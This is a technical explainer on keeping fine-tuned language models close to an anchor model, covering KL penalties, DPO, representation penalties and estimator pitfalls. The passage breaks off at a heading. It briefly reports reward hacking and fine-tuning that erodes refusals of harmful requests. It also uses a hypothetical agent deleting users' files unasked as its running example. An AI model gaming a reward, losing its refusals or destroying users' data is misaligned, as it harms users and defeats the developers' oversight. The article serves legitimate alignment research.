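# Choosing what a fine-tuned model should stay close to, and in which space

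## What does it mean to keep a fine-tuned model close to another model?

Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside a working language model, by training it on new examples or rewarding it for new results, until it does better at a new task. The same adjustments can damage what the model did well before, so developers often give the training a second aim of keeping the model near some earlier model. That earlier model is the *anchor* (many researchers call it the reference model), and the part of the training objective that grows with the distance from it is an *anchor penalty*.

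Two models can be close in one sense but not in another. They may give almost the same answers but differ greatly internally, or have nearly identical weights but give opposite answers to a dangerous request. A developer who writes an anchor penalty has to choose which kind of closeness to measure, and that choice determines what the penalty preserves.

### Probabilities, hidden states and weights

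A language model works on text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

On the way from text to probabilities the model passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each token of the text, it computes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The last hidden state in the last layer settles the prediction. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has a list of numbers of its own, $w_t$. The model multiplies the hidden state $h$ and $w_t$ entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities:

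$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x)\cdot w_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{h(x)\cdot w_{t'}}}$$

The *weights* are the stored numbers that define all this arithmetic, including the $w_t$. Training directly changes only the weights, and this changes the hidden states and probabilities that the model computes for each input.

### How the models follow one another

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is the *base model*, which continues text fluently but has had no training to follow instructions. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the base model to imitate example answers, which produces the *SFT model*.

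A third stage usually uses comparisons between answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model produces two answers to each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, starting from the SFT weights, so that its answers earn a higher reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can use that check instead of the reward model, and this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model that has finished its instruction and safety training is an *aligned model*, and customers often train it further for their own purposes.

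Further training can harm a model in at least three ways. The first is forgetting, where the model loses earlier abilities because the new task changes weights that the old tasks also relied on. The second is reward hacking, where the model scores well on the measured reward but does badly at what its designers wanted. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues saw a generator of drug-like molecules earn a high score with long chains of carbon atoms. The third is a loss of safe behaviour, which can happen even when the new data are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 ordinary training examples could raise the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from about zero to as much as 85.7%.

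### The general form of an anchor penalty

Nearly every anchor penalty fits one template:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{distance}(\text{trained model},\ \text{anchor};\ \text{inputs})$$

The task loss measures how badly the model does at the new task. Training minimizes the sum, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts relative to the task loss. At $\lambda = 0$ this is plain fine-tuning. As $\lambda$ grows, the model stays closer to the anchor but improves less on the task, and in the limit it matches the anchor, at least on the inputs where the developer measures the distance. Reinforcement learning makes the same trade-off, but it maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a loss, so its objective is the reward minus $\beta$ times the distance.

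*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) gives a practical reason for tying a model to an older model instead of mixing the old training data back in, which is that the data may be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to use again. A saved copy of the model is usually available, and its behaviour can stand in for the data. However, this also preserves the copy's mistakes, and the penalty discourages all *drift*, meaning any change relative to the anchor, whether or not the developer wants it.

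Filling in the template takes three choices, including a space and an anchor. The *space* is where distance is measured: output probabilities, hidden states or weights. The *anchor* is the model to stay close to, which may be the base model, the SFT model, the aligned model or a recent copy of the model in training. In RLHF, it is "often the SFT model", according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Staying close to an anchor can give the fine-tuned model only properties the anchor has, so closeness to a base model that never learned to refuse does not directly help the fine-tuned model refuse.

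The remaining choice is the *anchor inputs*, the texts or images on which to compare the two models. Li and Hoiem, working with image classifiers, used the new task's images. RLHF uses the prompts from the current training run and the answers the model has just written to them. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a handful of dangerous requests picked for the purpose. The penalty does not directly constrain the model on inputs unlike the anchor inputs, so any closeness there depends on generalisation. Plain distance between weights needs no inputs, but a version that weights each change by the Fisher matrix does, because the matrix measures how strongly small changes in each weight alter the model's outputs on a set of inputs.

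### KL divergence, in both directions

For output probabilities the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, which is one reason Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls "KL distance" colloquial. *Reverse KL*, KL(trained ‖ anchor), averages over the trained model's outputs, and *forward KL*, KL(anchor ‖ trained), averages over the anchor's outputs.

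Suppose a harmful request has only two possible answers, and fine-tuning has moved the model from refusing almost always to refusing half the time.

| Answer | Anchor | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Comply | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Reverse KL comes to

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} = -0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 \text{ nats}$$

and forward KL to

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} = 0.676 - 0.039 = 0.637 \text{ nats}$$

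The penalty for the same change is two and a half times as large in the reverse direction as in the forward direction. In the reverse direction, compliance is weighted by its probability under the trained model, one half, which is fifty times its probability under the anchor. In the forward direction, it is weighted by the anchor's probability, one in a hundred, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the drop in refusals.

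Swapping the two columns, so that the anchor is evenly divided and the fine-tuned model nearly always refuses, also swaps the two results. If a model entirely drops an answer that the anchor gave half the time, the reverse KL is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, and the forward KL is infinite. If a model starts giving an answer to which the anchor assigned zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite, but the forward KL may be small. Reverse KL therefore penalizes new behaviour heavily and narrowing lightly, while forward KL heavily penalizes abandoned behaviour.

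A real model has far too many possible answers to list, so training software estimates reverse KL from samples. The trained model writes an answer, and for each token the software subtracts the other model's log probability from the trained model's, then adds up the differences. In the example above, a sampled compliance contributes 3.91 and a sampled refusal −0.68, and the average over many samples approaches 1.61. A single sample's contribution can be negative, although the divergence itself never is. A reverse KL penalty also gives a simple formula for the policy that best balances reward against closeness, which is covered in the discussion of output penalties.

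### Where the penalty came from

Two lines of work led to the present practice. Li and Hoiem recorded the old network's label probabilities on the new task's images before training, then added a loss that kept those probabilities close to their recorded values, with a weight that set the balance between old tasks and new. Jaques and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning on sequences. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs and kept a fixed copy of it, then rewarded a second network for following rules of composition while penalizing its KL divergence from the copy. Before this training, 63% of notes belonged to excessively repeated runs; afterwards almost none did, and the melodies stayed closer to the statistics of real songs than they would have with reward alone. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues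 (2019) applied the penalty to OpenAI's GPT-2, using human comparisons as the source of reward. They penalized divergence from the pretrained model, which for the style tasks had first received extra training on books. On those tasks people judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead penalized divergence from the SFT model, which comes one stage later, to keep the outputs varied and similar to those on which the reward model had trained. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include such a term as of 2026, but notes in *Lecture 10* that several recent recipes for training agents leave it out.

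### The three spaces come apart

If distances in weights, hidden states and outputs rose and fell together, the choice of space would be a matter of convenience. They do not, and a layer with two hidden units is enough to show it. Each unit multiplies the input $x$ by an incoming weight, applies a fixed function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight; the layer adds the two results. With incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5, the layer computes

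$$2\,\sigma(3x) + 5\,\sigma(-x)$$

If the two units swap places and each keeps its own weights, the sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the output is the same for every $x$. But the weight vector changes from (3, −1, 2, 5) to (−1, 3, 5, 2). The straight-line distance between these vectors is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, which is more than the length of the original vector, $\sqrt{39}$, or about 6.2.

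*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many other weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. The reordering also applies to language models, most of which are transformers, because a transformer's feed-forward layers have the same property, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains. It matters most when comparing models from separate training runs. Fine-tuning starts at the anchor and takes small steps, so it is unlikely to end at a reordered copy. A developer should worry more about the opposite case, where a small change in weights has a large effect.

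The score formula shows that a small weight change can reverse a model's behavior. Suppose that a model refuses a request with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, that one token opens each kind of answer, and that the hidden state at that point has length 100. Moving the compliance token's vector by 0.1 in the direction of the hidden state raises its score by 100 × 0.1 = 10. This multiplies the odds of compliance over refusal by about 22,000 and cuts the probability of refusal from 99% to under 0.5%. A change of the same length at right angles to the hidden state would leave these probabilities unchanged, but plain weight distance is the same for both changes.

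Lu and colleagues observed the same thing in a real model. They trained an aligned model (their paper calls it the base model) towards harmful behaviour while a penalty held its weights near the starting point. Between two moments in that run, the share of answers that an automatic moderator classed as harmful rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the starting weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on a harmless task without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2 but produced a safer model. The harmful run was a stress test in which the optimiser worked steadily against the penalty, so it shows what can happen under a limit on weights but gives little evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning has this result. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) had raised the general worry years earlier and proposed limiting the change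 in a network's input–output function directly.

Hidden states sit between weights and outputs, and closeness in hidden states neither guarantees closeness in outputs nor follows from it. Rotating every final hidden state and every token vector together leaves all the scores unchanged but can move the hidden states far from where they were. A rotation is easy to recognise and undo. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a mild condition, two models with exactly equal output distributions must have hidden states related by a linear transformation. This guarantee fails when the distributions are merely close. For any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two models within it whose hidden states no linear transformation relates. The proof constructs such a pair by shuffling one model's token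 vectors to make the other, keeping the same most likely token for every input, and then lengthening the token vectors in both. Both models become almost certain of that token, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the hidden states stay as different as before.

Conversely, a model's behaviour can change even when its hidden states keep the distinction that matters. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the hidden states to tell harmful from harmless requests, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the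 probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, because the hidden states for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side.

In the models with weakened refusal, the raw hidden states at the end of the request also moved, by a median of about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, yet the probe still separated the two kinds of request as well as before. Penalizing raw distance at that position would have discouraged this movement even though it left the distinction intact, and would not have measured any change at the later position, where the separation shrank.

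## What does a penalty on the output distribution preserve, and what does it allow?

With reverse KL as the distance, the reinforcement learning objective for a given prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over whole answers $y$ (the *policy*), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the anchor's distribution, and $r(y)$ is the reward. This objective has an exact solution, which shows most of what the penalty preserves and allows.

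### The best distribution under the penalty

Since $r = \beta \ln e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm of the KL term:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that and gives

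$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Lambert works through the same derivation, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity on the right in compact form.

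Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The anchor gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. At $\beta = 1$, the weight of A is 0.9 and the weight of B is $0.1 \times e = 0.272$, so B's probability rises to 0.272/1.172, or 23%. At $\beta = 0.2$, the weight of B is $0.1 \times e^5 = 14.8$ and its probability is 94%. The anchor's nine-to-one odds for A still affect the result, but the reward multiplies B's weight by 148, which more than offsets them.

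The best policy multiplies the anchor's odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the same odds relative to each other. If the anchor writes correct proofs in three styles in the ratio 6:3:1, and every correct proof earns the same reward, the best policy keeps that ratio. If all wrong answers earn the same lower reward, it also keeps the anchor's mix of them but gives them less often.

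If the anchor gives an answer zero probability, that answer stays impossible whatever its reward. Real models rarely assign an exact zero, because the softmax that turns scores into probabilities never produces one. If an answer with an anchor probability of one in a billion earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the best policy gives that answer half the time at $\beta = 0.048$. In practice, though, reinforcement learning works from sampled answers, and a training run will probably never sample that one.

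### The anchor as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as a Bayesian update in which the anchor is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the evidence favours B by 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and by 148 to 1 at $\beta = 0.2$, so $\beta$ sets how strongly a unit of reward counts as evidence.

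On this reading, the penalty is part of the goal. Without it, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and credit the KL term with keeping text fluent and varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL term only counteracts this pressure and so needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the pressure, so that the KL term only has to keep the model near its anchor. The penalty's effect also depends on the anchor. In a theoretical study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*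 (2025) concludes that the penalty helps generalization when the starting model is already capable, though it lowers training accuracy somewhat, and may hinder learning when the starting model is weak.

Training may not reach the target that the formula describes. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, and they treat choosing the target and approximating it as separate problems, each with its own ways of failing.

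### What changes with forward KL

With forward KL in the objective, the best policy takes a different form, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-answer example, B now gets 32% at $\beta = 1$ and 82% at $\beta = 0.2$. The difference grows as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta = 0.05$, forward KL still leaves A about 4.5% of the probability, while reverse KL leaves it about two parts in a hundred million.

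Forward KL slows the loss of the answers most likely under the anchor but does not stop it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the highest-reward strategy gets at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the probability once the reward gap divided by $\beta$ reaches $(1 - p)/\epsilon$, where $p$ is that strategy's probability under the anchor. For B to get 99% in the example, $\beta$ has to fall to about 0.011 under forward KL, but only to 0.147 under reverse KL.

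Whether forward or reverse KL works better depends on what the developer wants. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned mathematics and then trained on general chat. On a scale where 100 is the mathematical ability before chat training and 0 is what remained after chat training with no penalty, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 73 with forward KL and 26 with reverse KL, and learned chat about equally well with either. The smallest model showed little difference (71 and 68). The 4-billion-parameter model kept 45 with forward KL, but with reverse KL it lost more mathematics than with no penalty. Minimizing forward KL amounts to imitating the anchor's answers, so some of this advantage may come from rehearsal. For learning mathematics rather than retaining it,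 *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL better on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than mathematical reasoning needs.

With either direction of KL, if the anchor sometimes answers wrongly, the best policy under the penalty does too, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves. This happens because KL divergence splits exactly into three parts, for the total probability of being correct, the mix of correct answers and the mix of wrong ones. A developer usually wants to keep only the mix of correct answers. The paper's CoKL method penalizes only that part, using forward KL, so the best policy under it is always correct and still varied. In the chat experiment at 1.7 billion parameters, CoKL kept 75, a small gain over forward KL's 73. It needs some way to tell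 correct answers from wrong ones.

### How training software computes the penalty

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions at each position, averaged over answers written by the trained model. Reinforcement learning already generates such answers, so the software can estimate the divergence by adding up the log-probability differences token by token.

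Training also needs the gradient of the penalty, meaning the direction in which to change the weights, and this is where implementations go wrong. The expected log ratio depends on the weights in two ways, because they determine both the log ratio of each answer and how often the model gives that answer. If a programmer puts the estimate into the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the software follows only the first of these. Tang and Munos show that for the plain log ratio, the resulting gradient averages exactly zero, so the "penalty" adds noise and restrains nothing. A popular alternative estimate is

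$$\rho - 1 - \ln\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, popularized a token-by-token penalty based on an estimate of reverse KL. The estimate has the same average as the log ratio, is never negative and usually varies less between samples. But differentiating it gives, on average, the gradient of forward KL, so a developer who meant to penalize reverse KL gets a different penalty with a different best policy. Applied token by token, it penalizes forward KL at each token, but on text that the trained model wrote. The resulting gradient does not match that of any standard divergence between whole answers.

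Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Training was stable when they subtracted the plain log ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, and when they used the GRPO version. Putting the plain log ratio in the loss made training unstable in many runs, and subtracting the alternative estimate from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ they tried. At $\beta = 0.05$, the version with the correct gradient scored higher than the GRPO version. The relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Two experiments "with a KL penalty" may therefore have tested different penalties, which makes their results harder to compare.

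In supervised fine-tuning, the software compares the two models at each position of the example answers. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, computed reverse KL over the entire vocabulary at each of these positions. This gives an exact value there, but it takes so much memory that they had to cut the number of examples each processor handled at once from four to one. In their reinforcement learning runs, they estimated the penalty from the tokens of 16 sampled answers per prompt. Sampling measures the penalty on text that the model itself produces, but it often misses rare behaviour. An act with a 1% probability per answer is absent from all 16 answers 85% of the time. The full-vocabulary calculation includes unlikely tokens, but only where they would follow the text of a training example.

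### A rare act can become much more common at little cost

Even an exact reverse KL puts little weight on rare acts. Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files without being asked in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and further training raises this to 1 in 100 while leaving the relative odds of everything else alone. The divergence then depends only on whether the act occurs:

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999} = 0.0461 - 0.0099 = 0.036 \text{ nats}$$

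Over a million tasks, deletions rise from 100 to 10,000. This adds only slightly more to the penalty than changing the balance between two equally good opening words from 50:50 to 63:37, which adds 0.034 nats. The log ratio for a deletion is large, at 4.6, but reverse KL multiplies it by the trained model's probability of deleting, which is still only 1%.

Rarer acts can grow by larger factors while adding less to the reverse KL. Raising an act's probability from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 adds about 0.011 nats. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that limiting reverse KL does not necessarily bound the ratio between the trained model's probability for an answer and the anchor's.

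The act can spread only if something in the training favours it, but a slight advantage can be enough. Elcock and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$ in their reinforcement learning runs. At that value, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, an advantage of 0.023 is enough for the best policy to delete files a hundred times as often.

The *chi-squared divergence* rises much faster in such cases:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\left(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

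For the rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, chi-squared comes to $0.0099^2/0.0001 + 0.0099^2/0.9999$, or about 0.98, which is 27 times the KL figure. For the rise from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, it is about 100. Chi-squared is larger because it averages the probability ratio itself, as the form on the right shows, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm. This also makes chi-squared hard to estimate from samples. An answer containing the deletion contributes 99 and every other answer contributes about −0.01, so a small batch usually contains no deletion and occasionally gives a huge estimate. Chi-squared penalties are also discussed as a defence against reward hacking, which raises separate questions.

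### A change of wording can cost as much as a change of meaning

KL divergence compares probabilities answer by answer, regardless of how similar two answers are. Suppose the anchor states the correct dose of a drug in two equivalent ways, each half the time, and after training the model always uses the first. Dropping any answer that the anchor gave half the time produces a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, which is 19 times the value for the extra file deletions. The value would be the same if one of the two statements gave a wrong dose, whether the model dropped the wrong statement or the right one. Chi-squared has the same problem, and its value is 1 in all these cases.

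A developer can achieve only so much by raising $\beta$, because a penalty strong enough to suppress a rare harmful act will also hold the model to the anchor's usual phrasing. If the new task requires a different style or format, that difference may account for most of the measured distance. A measure that treats paraphrases as close has to compare meanings, for instance through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

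### Direct preference optimization keeps the anchor inside the loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without training a reward model or sampling answers. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

so any policy implies a reward, up to a constant. DPO assumes that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the constant $\beta \ln Z$, which would be impossible to compute over all answers. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities for the preferred and the rejected answer:

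$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The anchor appears in the two denominators instead of in a separate penalty term, and $\beta$ has the same effect as before. In the example with answers A and B, suppose 73% of people prefer B. The implied reward gap is then 1, since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. With enough comparisons, DPO raises the probability of B from 10% to 23% at $\beta = 1$ and to 94% at $\beta = 0.2$, as reinforcement learning would.

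The equivalence depends on preference data that cover the possible answers and include some disagreement. If everyone prefers B to A, the implied reward gap is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as A's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss also constrains only the difference between two log ratios. If the anchor gives the preferred and rejected answers 10% each, a model that gives them 5% and 1% has a lower loss, even though the preferred answer has become less likely and 14 percentage points have moved to answers that nobody compared. Lambert describes one fix, which adds a term that rewards a high absolute probability for the preferred answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes a preference method whose online version keeps the fixed set of comparisons but adds a reverse KL penalty, estimated on answers that the model writes during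 training and that need no labels.

The same construction works for other divergences. An *f-divergence* has the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(u(y))$, where $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Setting $f(u) = u\ln u$ gives reverse KL, $-\ln u$ gives forward KL, and $(u-1)^2$ gives chi-squared. At the best policy, every answer with nonzero probability has reward $\beta f'(u)$ plus a constant, so the generalised method, f-DPO, replaces $\ln u$ in the loss with $f'(u)$. The table applies each divergence to the file-deletion example and to the reward objective with answers A and B.

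| Penalty | $f'(u)$ | Cost of the rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | B at β = 1 | B at β = 0.2 | B at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\ln u + 1$ | 0.036 | 23% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | 0.009 | 32% | 82% | 96% |
| Chi-squared | $2(u-1)$ | 0.98 | 14.5% | 32.5% | 100% |

The same $\beta$ is not equally strict in every row, but the way B's share grows is still informative. Of the three divergences, forward KL penalizes the rare act least and preserves A most strongly. Chi-squared restrains B strongly at first, then lets A disappear completely at $\beta = 0.05$, because its derivative, $2(u-1)$, falls only to −2 as $u$ approaches zero, whereas the other two derivatives fall without limit. For the same reason, chi-squared does not fit directly into f-DPO, which relies on every answer keeping some probability. A developer who wants to protect against both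 rare additions and complete losses could combine two divergences.

### Averaging the two models' scores

Gan and Zhu (2026), in *LAPO*, do without a penalty and put the anchor into the model that writes the answers. At each token, their method averages the scores (*logits*) that the trainable model and a frozen SFT model assign to the vocabulary, and turns the average into probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(t) \propto \pi_\theta(t)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)^{\alpha}$$

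The training answers are sampled from the mixture, and the reward is used to update only the trainable model $\pi_\theta$. This mixture minimizes the weighted sum of reverse KL divergences to the two models, so the method, which is applied at every token, is related to the KL penalty.

Under a geometric average, a token that the anchor makes very unlikely usually stays unlikely, even if the trainable model gives it a high probability. If the trainable model gives a token probability 0.5 and the anchor gives it 0.0001, an equally weighted geometric average gives it about 1%, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 25%. When Gan and Zhu mixed an SFT model with the untrained starting model on school mathematics problems, the mixture solved 55.6% with averaged scores at the best setting and 50.6% with averaged probabilities. The SFT model alone solved 39.8%.

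However, the veto weakens with training. Nothing in the objective stops the trainable model's scores from growing, and for any $\alpha$ below 1, some scores cancel the anchor's contribution entirely. Gan and Zhu recognise that growing scores can overwhelm the anchor. For the version of their method that adjusts $\alpha$ during training, they propose a check that gives all the weight to the anchor if it is more accurate on held-out problems and mixing no longer helps.

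In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the mixture beat GRPO with a KL penalty by 7% to 15% on the MATH benchmark and by 2% to 5% on two others. The comparison used only one penalty strength, $\beta = 0.01$, so a better-tuned penalty might narrow the gap. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. They did not test the suggestion that a frozen anchor could enforce safety rules in the same way. The reported accuracy is for the mixture, which requires running two models for every answer unless further training distils them into one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture solved 67.5% of MATH problems, while the trained model alone solved 53%, largely because it often failed to put its answer in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, the mixture solved 89% and the trained model alone solved 88.5%.

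## What does a penalty on internal representations preserve?

A representation penalty compares the hidden states of two models, whereas an output penalty compares only their final outputs. At each training step, the same text is run through the model being trained and a frozen copy of the anchor. The distance term of the loss is the sum of the squared differences between their hidden states at chosen layers. Because the text does not depend on the trained model's weights, ordinary differentiation gives the right gradient, without the estimator problems of reverse KL.

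### Keeping concepts in image models

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, built a penalty of this kind for image models and called it LDIFS, for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". They worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions. Fine-tuning it on one task, such as classifying satellite photographs, made it worse at recognising things outside that task. Their loss was

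$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LDIFS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\Phi_{\theta}(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss, the $x_i$ are the new task's training images, $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ are the current and original weights, and $\Phi$ joins the features from several layers into one vector. Preserving only the last layer's features did little to reduce forgetting.

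Mukhoti and colleagues measured forgetting by freezing the fine-tuned network, training a new linear classifier on its features for each of the other datasets, and comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original network's features. After fine-tuning on satellite photographs, average accuracy on the other datasets fell by 3.75 points with no penalty and by 0.85 points with a penalty on weight distance, but rose by 1.32 points with LDIFS. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, it fell by 8.73, 2.11 and 0.29 points respectively. In both cases, accuracy on the new task stayed within a point of plain fine-tuning. The weights moved further under LDIFS than under the weight penalty, but the features stayed closer to the original network's.

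The test fitted a new classifier each time, so these results show only that the features still held the information, not that an unchanged classifier, or the later layers of a language model, would still use it in the same way. The chat models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned, for example, kept the information needed to refuse but often did not use it. Researchers have since tried LDIFS on language models to guard against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

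### A large change can be harmless and a small one decisive

Squared distance weights every coordinate of the hidden state equally, but later layers may depend heavily on some coordinates and hardly at all on others. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $(a, b)$, and the later layers use only $a$, refusing a request with probability $1/(1+e^{-20a})$. For one harmful request, the anchor's hidden state is $(0.2, 3)$.

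| Hidden state | Squared distance from anchor | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 3), the anchor | 0 | 98% |
| (0.2, 8) | 25 | 98% |
| (−0.2, 3) | 0.16 | 2% |

The penalty is 156 times as large for the harmless change as for the one that reverses the answer. A developer could raise $\lambda$ until the penalty prevented the reversal, but this would also almost freeze $b$, which may need to change for the new task.

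Real models show a similar mismatch between layers. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to the task by approximating the effect of corrupting that connection. The important components were concentrated in particular layers, which were largely not the layers that fine-tuning had changed most. These components served the new task, so the study is only indirect evidence about old behaviour, but it gives a reason to doubt that the layers that change most are the ones most worth constraining.

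### Measures that ignore rotation

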